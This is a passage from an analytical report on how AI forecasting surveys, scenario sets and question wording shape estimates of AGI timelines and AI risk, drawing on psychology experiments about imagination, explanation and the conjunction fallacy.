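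The 40 per cent figure is correct for this one forecaster but may be wrong for the panel. The Institute took the median of each set of answers separately, and the expert with the median probability need not be the one with the median year. Here are three invented forecasters:

| Forecaster | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | 27% |
| B | 80% | 90% | 72% |
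| C | 40% | 50% | 20% |

The medians of the first two columns are 80 and 50 per cent, as in the real survey, but the median chance by 2050 is 27 per cent. If A and C swapped their answers in the middle column, the median chance would rise to 45 per cent, although the medians of the first two columns would not change. To get the panel's true figure, the Institute would have to multiply each expert's answers together before taking the median.

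The Institute at least asked whether AGI would arrive, whereas *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), an older expert survey, told people to assume that high-level machine intelligence "will at some point exist", then asked how soon AI would greatly surpass humans in most professions. The median answer was a 10 per cent chance within two years and 75 per cent within 30 years. Someone who thought high-level machine intelligence impossible could have given the same answers. The survey also asked about only those two periods, so readers can't tell whether respondents expected the change after five years or 25.

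### What counts as AGI

The Institute defines AGI as commercially available AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This definition is demanding because it covers every such occupation. If AI surpassed lawyers, accountants and programmers in 2032 but diplomats only in 2055, it would not count as AGI until 2055.

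In a footnote, the Institute instead describes the milestone as AI that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The best person in a profession is a much higher standard than the 90th percentile, while "the vast majority" of tasks may be a lower standard than 90 per cent in every occupation, so a journalist who read only the footnote would report a different forecast.

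AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, has shown how much the wording of a question matters. It asked some participants about high-level machine intelligence, defined as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others about full automation of labour, defined as the point when people could build machines to do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

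An occupation consists of tasks, so the definitions, taken literally, imply that full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. Yet in the 2023 survey the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation. Respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and full automation the same chance by 2037.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review of the field, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) explain the gap by saying that full automation also requires AI to be deployed across the economy. But AI Impacts defined full automation as the point when people could build the machines, whether or not employers used them. Some respondents may still have been thinking about employers. Others may have pictured a whole job, with its responsibilities and personal contact,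 and found it harder to imagine a machine doing that than doing a list of tasks.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date moved 13 years earlier for high-level machine intelligence and 48 years earlier for full automation. In 2023, the choice between these two milestones changed the answer by more than five times as much as a year of AI progress had changed the forecast for high-level machine intelligence.

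AI Impacts also varied how it asked for dates. In its fixed-years version, participants gave the probability that AI would reach a milestone by a particular year. In its fixed-probabilities version, they gave the year by which the probability would reach a particular level. Someone who names 2047 as the year when the chance reaches 50 per cent should also answer "50 per cent" when asked about 2047. But Sarma and colleagues report that framing effects can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

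Metaculus asks about both a weaker and a stronger form of AGI. In late July 2026, it listed forecasts of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Sarma and colleagues write that forecasts tied to capability thresholds such as these have moved from about 50 years away to about five years from 2025, even when the criteria include robotics.

The Metaculus date is 18 years earlier than the Institute's, but the two forecasts are of different events. The Institute's threshold includes every non-physical occupation, and its date is conditional on arrival before 2100. Different people also answered the two questions. Scott Alexander's AGI forecast and the Automated Coder forecasts by Lifland and colleagues use different thresholds again. If everyone forecast the same milestone, some of the disagreement would disappear, but not all of it. Sarma and colleagues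 note that even people who work in the same organisation and use the same definition and data reach very different conclusions.

### Closing dates and events that don't count

When a forecasting question has a closing date, a forecast of a later date can be recorded as a "no". The median date for full automation in the 2023 AI Impacts survey was 2116. If AI Impacts had used the Institute's closing date of 2100, nobody could have given that answer. AI Impacts would have reported that full automation was unlikely this century, and readers might have thought the respondents considered it unlikely ever to happen.

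Closing dates also have advantages. Forecasters can be scored in their lifetimes only on questions that close soon, and a government planning for 2030 has little use for a date in the next century. The Institute's near-term questions have already produced useful surprises. In the spring survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80 per cent success. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR put Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

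Exact rules for a forecasting question can exclude events that most people would count. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2030 the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered a halt to foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The order did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. The rule is clear and the Institute applied it properly, but the order is still relevant to anyone using the forecast to judge how willing governments are to restrain AI.

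### Slow, moderate and rapid progress

The Institute has also asked forecasters to choose between three levels of AI capability for the end of 2030. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, summarise them:

- Slow: AI writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student and can handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. Robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
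- Moderate: AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days. Robots wash dishes as quickly as people, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
- Rapid: AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can finish years of research in months or days and write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize.

On average, economists gave slow progress a probability of 38.6 per cent, moderate progress 47.4 per cent and rapid progress 14.0 per cent. Superforecasters were more cautious, giving 45.0 per cent to slow progress and 12.6 per cent to rapid. The probabilities had to add up to 100 per cent, and there was no option for progress slower than the slow scenario or faster than the rapid one.

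The organisers told forecasters to choose the scenario that matched best overall, so someone who expected AI to stop improving had to answer "slow", as did someone who expected exactly what the slow scenario describes. The 38.6 per cent for "slow" therefore combines the OECD's Progress Stalls scenario with a good deal of progress, and the 14.0 per cent for "rapid" combines the rapid scenario with full superintelligence. Karger and colleagues conclude that most respondents expect significant advances, but their question can't show how many expect almost none.

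Murphy and colleagues described the same category, the slow scenario, as progress stopping "at close-to-current levels", and reported that the average expert gave it a 28 per cent chance. But the slow scenario has AI handling half of the jobs that take eight hours, while the OECD's starting point for software in late 2025 was tasks of about two hours.

Yarrow Bouchard argued in a comment on a blog post about the survey that the slow scenario was far too ambitious to serve as the minimum. Bouchard put the chance of AI developing the scenario's capabilities by the end of 2030 at well under 0.1 per cent, and noted that forecasters on Metaculus did not expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. The objection is reasonable for robots but has become less convincing for software, given METR's 12-hour time horizon of February 2026, although METR's tasks may be tidier than real freelance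 work. Because one label covers both software and robots, a forecaster who expects excellent software and useless robots has no good answer to choose.

*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a blog post by titotal, is about a different problem. In 2025 the Institute asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030. Murphy and colleagues then reported the average answer for "rapid", 23 per cent, as the chance of rapid progress.

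A share of votes is not a probability. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. She expects 90 per cent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20 per cent to choose it mistakenly if it doesn't. The share of votes she should expect is:

(0.23 × 0.90) + (0.77 × 0.20) = 0.36

She would answer 36 per cent, even though her probability of rapid progress is 23 per cent. Many panelists probably gave their own probability instead, though nobody can now tell how many, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question.

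The Institute corrected the report's wording but defended asking about the panel. People may still disagree in 2030 about how rapid progress has been, whereas a vote gives a result that the Institute can use to score forecasters. Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, said the error had no large effect on the main findings, and titotal agreed that it did not invalidate the rest of the report. titotal proposes asking experts for both a direct probability, to learn what they believe, and a prediction about the panel, to test their accuracy.

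The AGI question of 2026 avoids this mistake because forecasters give the probability that a majority will agree. But the 80 per cent still refers to the panel's verdict. A forecaster could be certain that AGI will arrive and still answer 80 per cent because she expects her colleagues to keep raising the standard.

### Forecasts that depend on a condition

The Institute's scenarios are more useful as conditions for forecasts than as a complete list of futures. Karger and colleagues asked economists about annual US economic growth in the years up to 2050, both overall and assuming rapid AI progress by 2030. The median forecast was 2.5 per cent overall and 3.5 per cent with rapid progress. Economists also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62 to 55 per cent by 2050 if progress was rapid. They gave rapid progress only a 14 per cent chance, so a headline that economists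 expect AI to push millions out of work would omit an unlikely condition.

Karger and colleagues used these answers to separate disagreement about AI from disagreement about the economy. They found that experts differed mainly over what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less over how quickly AI would improve. This finding is useful to anyone who assumes that the economic debate is really about AI timelines. But the method may understate disagreement about AI itself, because people who expect a complete stall and people who expect modest gains both have to choose "slow".

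The Forecasting Research Institute also used the scenarios to ask experts how likely an AI-related catastrophe is by 2100, defined as one that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the probability at 2 per cent if progress to 2030 is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. Readers who see only the 10 per cent may mistake it for the experts' overall estimate. Speed may not explain the whole difference between the two figures, because a world with rapid progress may differ in other ways, such as in how fiercely countries compete. The Institute says only that the comparison partially identifies the added risk.

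### Whether tournaments correct narrow scenarios

Forecasting tournaments and surveys can put back futures that scenario writers leave out. Both endings of *AI 2027* contain superintelligence, whereas the Institute's median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the panel would not recognise AGI this century. The Institute also asked how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale from a successful product, such as a leading brand of windscreen wipers, to something comparable to the rise of humans. Experts gave a 35 per cent chance that AI would matter about as much as electricity, 35 per cent that it would matter more and 30 per cent that it would matter less. The scale includes outcomes in which AI disappoints, which the UK analysts judged unlikely.

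Forecasters can also help choose the categories. In its first survey, the Institute asked panelists to describe AI's main cognitive limitations in their own words. It grouped the answers into seven categories, including poor long-term memory and shallow reasoning, and later asked how serious each would be in 2030. It did the same with barriers to adoption, including restrictive regulation.

Forecasters can find out that they were wrong by checking their predictions against results, which no one can do with a scenario that has no probabilities. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75 per cent by 2030 on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The technology outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version of the fourth tier, which is harder.

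Tournament organisers often take their categories from the same scenarios that they might be expected to correct. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a set of questions designed around the idea that AI that improves AI could lead to an explosion in capabilities. Panelists could say that this was unlikely, and asking them is better than assuming it. But they spent their time on that mechanism rather than on, say, whether specialised systems might prove more useful than general ones.

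Scenario writers also use forecasts. Convergence Analysis, a research group that recommends using scenarios to find the right questions to forecast, describes a study by Kilian and colleagues with 14 factors and 15,116,544 possible combinations. Kilian's team surveyed experts about each factor and used their forecasts to reduce the combinations to four scenarios. If forecasters then estimate the chances of those four, they won't discover a future that the original experts overlooked.

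Forecasters' accuracy on AI is also uncertain. Convergence Analysis cites an analysis that found Metaculus's forecasts only narrowly beat chance in a 2019 tournament on AI progress, though a study of other AI questions found a better record. Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody can yet check AGI forecasts against the outcome, that AI often masters leading benchmarks within two years of their release, and that influential forecasting models lack independent validation. They find it somewhat reassuring that surveys, prediction markets and models have all moved towards earlier dates. But these methods are less independent than this agreement suggests, because forecasters follow the same benchmarks and read one another's work.

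On the evidence so far, tournaments are better at widening the range of dates and outcomes than the range of causes. The Institute's panel gave dates for AGI that spanned decades, but its forecast does not separate a technical failure from a decision to stop, because either would make the date later or the probability lower.

Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how forecasts would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices. The range of answers would then reflect policy, but such questions are easy to get wrong because governments are most likely to restrict AI when it looks dangerous. Forecasters may therefore expect more harm in worlds with restrictions, even if they believe restrictions work.

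With invented numbers, suppose AI is equally likely to turn out dangerous or fairly safe, and restrictions always halve the risk of catastrophe:

| Type of AI | Chance of restrictions | Risk with restrictions | Risk without restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 80% | 10% | 20% |
| Fairly safe | 10% | 1% | 2% |

A forecaster with these beliefs would put the risk at about 9 per cent if governments restrict AI and about 5 per cent if they don't. A minister could easily conclude that restrictions nearly double the risk.

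To avoid this, the Institute could ask how much a policy would change the risk in a world that is otherwise the same. Karger and colleagues have already asked forecasters how much each of six economic policies would change growth and employment, both overall and if AI progress is rapid. The same kind of question would work for an agreed slowdown in AI development.

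## How imagining an outcome changes its perceived likelihood

Picturing an outcome beforehand can change people's answers to a forecasting question, as can the question's wording. Since the 1970s, psychologists have asked people to imagine or explain a possible event and then judge its likelihood. The event usually seems more likely afterwards. If readers of scenarios respond in the same way, a scenario published without a probability could still make its outcome seem more likely to them.

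Most of these experiments are about elections, sport, illness or crime. They also differ from ordinary reading, because participants usually had to imagine or explain the outcomes themselves.

### Outcomes that are easy or hard to imagine

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) describes an experiment in which 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 US presidential election. Those who imagined a Carter victory rated it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or bad season for a leading college football team. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but it did not change their predictions of the team's record.

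Carroll explained the results with the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. This often works, because common events are easy to remember. But an event can also come to mind easily because an experimenter has just asked about it.

Imagining an event can affect behaviour too. Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter reported in 1982 that homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe when they later had the chance. This is weaker evidence about perceived probability, because imagining the benefits may have made the service more attractive as well as making a subscription seem more likely. Attractiveness presumably does not explain another result from the same research, that people who imagined being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them.

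In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues tested whether an outcome seems less likely after people struggle to imagine it. They varied how easy a disease's symptoms were to imagine. People who imagined catching the disease with easily pictured symptoms thought they were more likely to get it, while those who tried to imagine the difficult symptoms thought they were less likely to get it.

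Adding an alternative future to a set of AI scenarios may make that future seem less likely if it is described badly. *AI 2040*, for example, only sketches a permanent shutdown, so readers who try to picture it have to work out for themselves how inspectors would enforce it. If they fail, they may think the shutdown less likely than if they had never tried.

Later research has found similar effects in other settings. In *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, mock jurors gave more weight to a defendant's claim that a DNA match was a coincidence when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would also match. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* cites two studies from 2021. In one, only older adults saw a higher risk of spreading a virus after imagining a personalised scenario. The other found that pairing facts with imagined consequences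 improved people's perception of risk. Imagining an outcome can therefore raise its perceived likelihood by correcting an estimate that was too low.

### Why explaining an outcome makes it seem likelier

In a 1977 experiment, Ross and colleagues gave people the case history of a psychiatric patient and asked them to explain why the patient might later have committed suicide or contributed to the Peace Corps. The participants knew the event was hypothetical but still thought it more likely after explaining it.

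*Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991) reviews studies of this kind and proposes a common cause. To explain or imagine something, people temporarily assume that it is true and ask how well it accounts for the evidence. While doing so, they look for facts that fit and interpret ambiguous facts in its favour. This makes them more confident that it is true, and they keep some of that confidence after the task is over, at the expense of alternatives they did not consider.

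Suppose a civil servant has to explain why AI came to do most office work by 2032. She might point to the rapid growth in the length of software tasks AI can complete. If she had to explain why it didn't, she might point out that those tasks are tidier than real jobs. Both facts were available to her from the start, but each exercise would make her think of only one.

Koehler's account also fits one of Carroll's results. Carroll asked some participants to explain the event as well as imagine it, and their predictions were no different from those of people who had only imagined it. If assuming that something is true is enough to raise confidence in it, explaining it need not add anything. But Koehler's account does not by itself explain why a disease with hard-to-picture symptoms came to seem less likely, so ease of imagining probably matters too.

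The basic finding has held up well. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) lists experiments that found it for elections, sporting events, theories about society and events in participants' own lives. In one of these, the increase in confidence was still present a week later. Much more recently, Tešić and Hahn also described the research as consistent.

### How extra detail can raise an estimate

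Explaining one outcome can make people overconfident about it. Adding a cause to an outcome can lead them into the conjunction fallacy, which breaks a basic rule of probability:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

B happens every time A and B happen together, so the combination can't be more likely than B alone.

Tversky and Kahneman tested whether forecasters make this mistake at a congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Their 115 participants were mostly professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance of an outcome in 1983, and another estimated the chance of the same outcome together with a possible cause. The researchers also gave similar problems to 245 students. These were the average estimates (geometric means):

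| Participants | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | The Soviet Union invades Poland, and relations are suspended: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |
| Students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people: 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000: 3.1% |

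Estimates of the probability that US-Soviet relations would break down more than tripled when the scenario included an invasion of Poland, although this detail ruled out every other way for relations to break down. Adding higher oil prices to a scenario with a large drop in oil consumption had a smaller effect. Tversky and Kahneman thought this was because a large drop in consumption already makes people think of higher prices.

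The result also has a more charitable interpretation. Each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. Mentioning the invasion may have reminded some forecasters of a real danger that the others had overlooked. If so, the lower estimate was the worse one, and the experiment shows how much people miss when they are given an outcome without a story, not that the story misled them.

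However, Tversky and Kahneman also found the fallacy when people saw both versions. They asked 115 undergraduates whether a man chosen at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. Fifty-eight per cent chose the second. When the researchers changed the question so that a different, unrelated man was over 55, the error rate fell to 29 per cent. The link between age and heart attacks apparently made the combination convincing.

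Adding a motive can likewise make an outcome seem more likely. Students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked possible findings. For one group, the findings included that he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police", and half of them ranked this as more likely than that he was a drug addict. For another group, the finding was simply that he had killed an employee. Only 23 per cent of them ranked it above drug addiction, even though the shorter statement covers every motive.

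Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are to happen together. A diplomatic break would be quite likely after an invasion of Poland, and this raises people's estimate of the chance that both will happen. A reader of *AI 2027* might likewise judge that an arms race is likely after China steals an American model, and forget to ask how likely the theft is.

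The size of the effect depends on the wording. In *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, Collins describes the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's argument that many such biases disappear when researchers ask about frequencies instead of probabilities. Asking for percentages does not always remove the error. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of the men surveyed fitted each description of heart attacks and age, 65 per cent still gave the more specific group the higher figure. People can also recognise correct reasoning. In a problem about rolls of a die, 76 per cent of 88 students chose a valid argument over an appealing but mistaken one, although a similar argument had been much less effective in a problem about a woman's personality.

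Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but warned against using them as the main way to judge probability. One of their reasons was that a plan succeeding through a series of likely steps makes a good story, while its failure could come from any of many unlikely causes. Suppose ten independent obstacles each have a 7 per cent chance of preventing AGI by 2035. No single obstacle makes a convincing story, but the chance that at least one of them prevents AGI by then is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52 per cent.

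### What happens to the futures under "other"

A list of futures can also distort judgement by naming some possibilities separately and grouping the rest together. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, propose that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. "Death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" covers the same deaths as "accidental death", but people tend to give the longer description a higher probability because it brings more causes to mind.

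In the theory, each description has a level of support, meaning the strength of the evidence for it that a person thinks of. The judged probability of a possibility *H* rather than its alternative *A* is:

*P*(*H*, *A*) = *s*(*H*) / [*s*(*H*) + *s*(*A*)]

Here *s* stands for support. Listing the parts of *H* separately tends to raise its support and so its judged probability, while listing the parts of *A* lowers the judged probability of *H*.

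In this invented example, there are only six possible futures for 2050. AGI exists in three of them, where either one company controls it, many countries have it, or nobody can control it. It does not exist in the other three, because research has stalled, governments have agreed to stop, or specialised systems have proved more useful. A reader gives each future 20 units of support when it has its own line. When three futures share a line, she thinks of only half the evidence for them, so she gives them 30 units in total instead of 60.

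| What the list contains | Support for AGI | Support for no AGI | Judged chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six futures | 60 | 60 | 50% |
| Three AGI futures and "other" | 60 | 30 | 67% |
| "AGI" and three futures without it | 30 | 60 | 33% |

The reader knows the same facts in every row, yet her estimate is twice as high in the middle row as in the last. None of the lists excludes any future, because "other" covers every future not listed. An author could truthfully say that the set allowed for a world without AGI, even though its layout made that world seem less likely.

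The same process can push the total above 100 per cent. If she judges each of the six futures separately against the other five combined, those five get 50 units instead of 100. Each future then has a judged chance of 20/70, or about 29 per cent, and the six add up to 171 per cent.

The Forecasting Research Institute required probabilities to add up to 100 per cent, but the way outcomes are grouped can still affect how likely they seem. According to support theory, its forecasters would probably give a complete stall and considerable progress more probability in total if these were separate categories instead of both being part of "slow". The Institute could test this by splitting the category for a random half of its panel.

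The theory is less reliable as an exact formula. It implies that when there are only two possibilities, people's separate estimates for them should add up to 100 per cent. Idson, Krantz and colleagues reported totals both above and below that in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*. The example therefore shows which way a list can push an estimate, but it would take an experiment to measure how far.

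### Explaining a second outcome

The most direct remedy is to make people explain a different outcome as well. Hirt and Markman tested this with 115 people who knew about baseball. It was early in the 1993 season, and participants read about the seven teams in one division of the National League. Some then explained how the Montreal Expos might have finished first. Others did this and then explained a victory by another team. Finally, everyone estimated the Expos' chance of winning:

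| Whose victory participants explained | Average chance given to the Expos |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| Expos | 69% |
| Expos, then St. Louis Cardinals | 45% |
| Expos, then Chicago Cubs | 51% |
| Expos, then a team of their own choice | 45% |
| Expos, then Florida Marlins | 64% |

Explaining one victory raised the estimate by 23 percentage points, but explaining a second, believable one removed most or all of the increase. Explaining a victory by the Marlins, a new team that hardly anyone expected to win, made no significant difference. Participants who did so also remained about as confident as those who had explained only the Expos' victory.

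The second explanation seems to have worked by making people consider other teams as well. Those who explained a win for the Cardinals or the Cubs did not rank that team any higher. Instead, they ranked the Philadelphia Phillies higher, although the researchers had not asked them to explain a Phillies win. The Phillies were leading the division at the time and went on to win it.

Shell's "three miracles" scenario played the same role as the Marlins because managers could not believe in it. A set of AI scenarios with a token slow future could unintentionally have the same effect. The OECD's Progress Stalls scenario is at particular risk of this because it was already out of date for software when it appeared.

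Another of Hirt and Markman's experiments gives less support to critics who think a set of scenarios must include a different outcome. In it, 548 students read about two football teams. Some explained a narrow win and then a convincing win by the same team, and their estimates were no more biased than those of students who had explained a win for each side. By analogy, two scenarios that both end in superintelligence might still remind readers that events could go differently. But the students knew that either team could win, whereas readers of an AI scenario may have no clear idea of the alternative to superintelligence.

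The remedy can also leave a mistaken belief in place. In a third experiment, 307 students looked for a link between risk-taking and success as a firefighter in evidence that the researchers had balanced so that there was none. Students who explained nothing still estimated a correlation of 0.32, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Those who had to explain a positive relationship estimated 0.65, and those who explained two different relationships estimated between 0.26 and 0.33. The second explanation cancelled the effect of the first, but these students still saw about as strong a link as those who had explained nothing.

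*Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation* (Litchfield and Fan, 2007) reports that Hirt and colleagues repeated the finding about plausibility in 2004. It also describes an earlier experiment by Craig Anderson in which a second explanation reduced the bias, but people still leaned towards whatever they had explained first. Anderson was more successful at making both possibilities seem plausible when people explained them before seeing any data. This supports the usual advice that planners should develop several scenarios together, before anyone has a favourite.

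### Experiments with scenario planning itself

In the experiments above, people chose between outcomes researchers had supplied, while planners have to think of the outcomes themselves. Litchfield and Fan studied this harder task with a case about a burger chain whose employees were stealing food. Participants who produced several explanations gave more detailed alternatives and were more willing to delay action to look for information. But having several good explanations could also make people feel they needed less data. A minister with five well-written AI scenarios could similarly feel that the subject was covered.

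Litchfield and Fan noted that rigorous studies of scenario planning were scarce. The best-known ones reached different conclusions, partly because they measured different things.

Paul Schoemaker reported in 1993 that business students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with scenarios, which suggests they had become less overconfident. In 1996, Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek found that conflicting scenarios widened people's ranges, but that reading scenarios also raised people's stated confidence in their forecasts.

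In 2005, the political scientist Philip Tetlock described exercises in which experts considered detailed scenarios for the futures of countries such as Canada. Afterwards, the experts gave too much probability to too many of the scenarios, so that the totals exceeded 100 per cent. The experts most open to different ideas, who were generally the better forecasters, were especially prone to this error.

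Schoemaker's and Tetlock's findings are compatible. Someone who takes a new possibility seriously should widen her range and lower the probabilities of the possibilities she had already considered. Tetlock's experts did not lower them enough. Schoemaker's measure could not have revealed this mistake, because a person can widen a range without assigning a probability to each future inside it. Most AI scenario sets do not require probabilities either, so their users could make the same mistake without noticing.

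Two later studies looked mainly at decisions. In 2013, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found that scenario planning made students less susceptible to framing, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. In 2015, Shardul Phadnis and colleagues reported that using several scenarios did not consistently make transport experts less confident in their judgements of long-term investments. The experts rated an investment higher or lower depending on how useful it would be in the scenario they had just considered, and they came to prefer more flexible investments.

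The experts' existing knowledge may partly explain why they differed from Schoemaker's students. Hirt and Markman found that explaining an Expos victory affected knowledgeable baseball fans less than it affected other participants. The task also matters, because an expert can become more confident in a flexible investment when she is less sure about the future. An official who studies the UK's AI scenarios might therefore choose a better policy and still overestimate the chance of every future in the set.

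## Experiments with forecasts and stories about AI

In experiments, forecasts about AI have usually changed people's beliefs less than research on imagined outcomes would suggest. In one of the largest experiments, political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave Americans forecasts of when AI would threaten jobs, with dates that spanned 34 years. The forecasts barely changed people's expectations or policy views.

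UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a university news release, describes Menon and Zhang's March 2024 survey of 2,440 US adults, whom they randomly divided into four groups. Three groups each read that AI able to replace many kinds of workers, from software engineers to nurses, would arrive by a particular date, either 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth group received no date. Everyone then estimated when AI would take over their own and other people's jobs, said how worried they were about losing work, and rated policies such as limits on automation.

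People who read a forecast expected automation somewhat sooner, but their support for retraining or a universal basic income hardly changed. UC Merced gives no effect sizes. It first attributes a slight rise in anxiety to shorter timelines, but then reports that only the 2060 date raised worry significantly. Menon and Zhang suggested that people may have found the distant date more credible.

The survey was big enough to detect fairly small effects. With four equal groups of 610 people, it would have detected a difference of 0.16 standard deviations between two groups about four times in five. A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary, and a shift of 0.16 would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 56th.

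But all three forecasts described the same outcome, and none mentioned the possibility that AI might never replace these workers or that governments might prevent it. People who already considered automation certain could have given the same answers whichever date they read, and so could people who dismissed all the dates. The experiment is good evidence that a date alone has little effect on policy views, but it does not show whether people thought the outcome was inevitable.

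### Arguments and essays about AI risk

AI experts also changed their minds very little, though the evidence for this is thinner. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 graduate students and published authors, about a tenth of those invited. Each was randomly assigned one of four texts:

- an excerpt from "Situational Awareness", in which Leopold Aschenbrenner describes a dramatic near future for AI
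- a summary of AI safety concerns by the computer scientist Stuart Russell
- Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a warning that focuses on other technologies
- a *WIRED* article about AI that mentions neither AGI nor a threat to humanity's existence, as a baseline.

The experts rated nine statements, including "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", on a five-point scale before and after reading. Their concern about catastrophic risk rose slightly, but the change was not statistically significant. They reacted similarly to "Situational Awareness" and the *WIRED* article, which Field takes as support for the idea that experts hold robust worldviews. The sample is too small to show this. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per text, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference between texts.

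The effect may also have been small because the experts were free to argue against the reading, unlike participants in the older psychology experiments, who had to explain an outcome. One expert complained that the reading extrapolated naively from a graph, and another dismissed it as "dramatic narrativization".

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans in total, most of them in one large poll. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI, if developed, would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one of eleven arguments and estimated again. In the large poll, 20 per cent raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it and 65 per cent left it unchanged. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

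That is weak evidence that the arguments worked. If about 100 people moved up and 75 moved down, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in 15. Also, participants rated a dummy argument, which claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to music production, the third most compelling of the eleven.

Listing counterarguments seemed to make more difference. When AI Impacts printed objections below each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. When it removed the objections, estimates rose overall. This resembles Hirt and Markman's baseball experiment, in which explaining a second team's victory removed most of the effect of explaining the first team's. But only 40 people saw the objections, and AI Impacts compared separate polls, so other differences between them may have contributed.

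The Forecasting Research Institute gave people much more time to consider opposing views. In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 people concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. The concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent.

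Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they still disagreed. But the Institute had deliberately recruited people who disagreed strongly, and it had no comparison group that skipped the discussions. Its results therefore provide little evidence about how an undecided reader would respond.

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. These three evidently did not think the catastrophe was inevitable, since they expected human responses to affect its probability.

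The two groups' answers were much closer when the Institute extended the period to a thousand years and included other severe harms, such as very low human wellbeing. The sceptics' median was 30 per cent and the concerned group's was 40 per cent. These changes to the question narrowed the gap far more than eight weeks of debate did.

Two smaller studies provide only weak evidence. In a pilot experiment, 42 members of an online chat group estimated the chances of four kinds of US-China cooperation on AI over the next 100 years. About half first imagined being the US president during a crisis. In the scenario, China was about to hand control of its military to a rapidly self-improving AI, and the president had to decide whether to order a strike.

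Those who considered the crisis thought all four kinds of cooperation were more likely than the other group did. For example, they gave a robust mutual pause in AI development a 19 per cent chance, compared with 13 per cent in the other group. If this effect is real, a frightening story about an AI race might make people more hopeful about avoiding one. But each group had only about 21 people, so a few unusual answers could account for the difference, and the participants all came from a single online group and may not resemble other readers. Having to decide whether to order a strike, which 38 per cent of them did, may also have affected them more than the story did.

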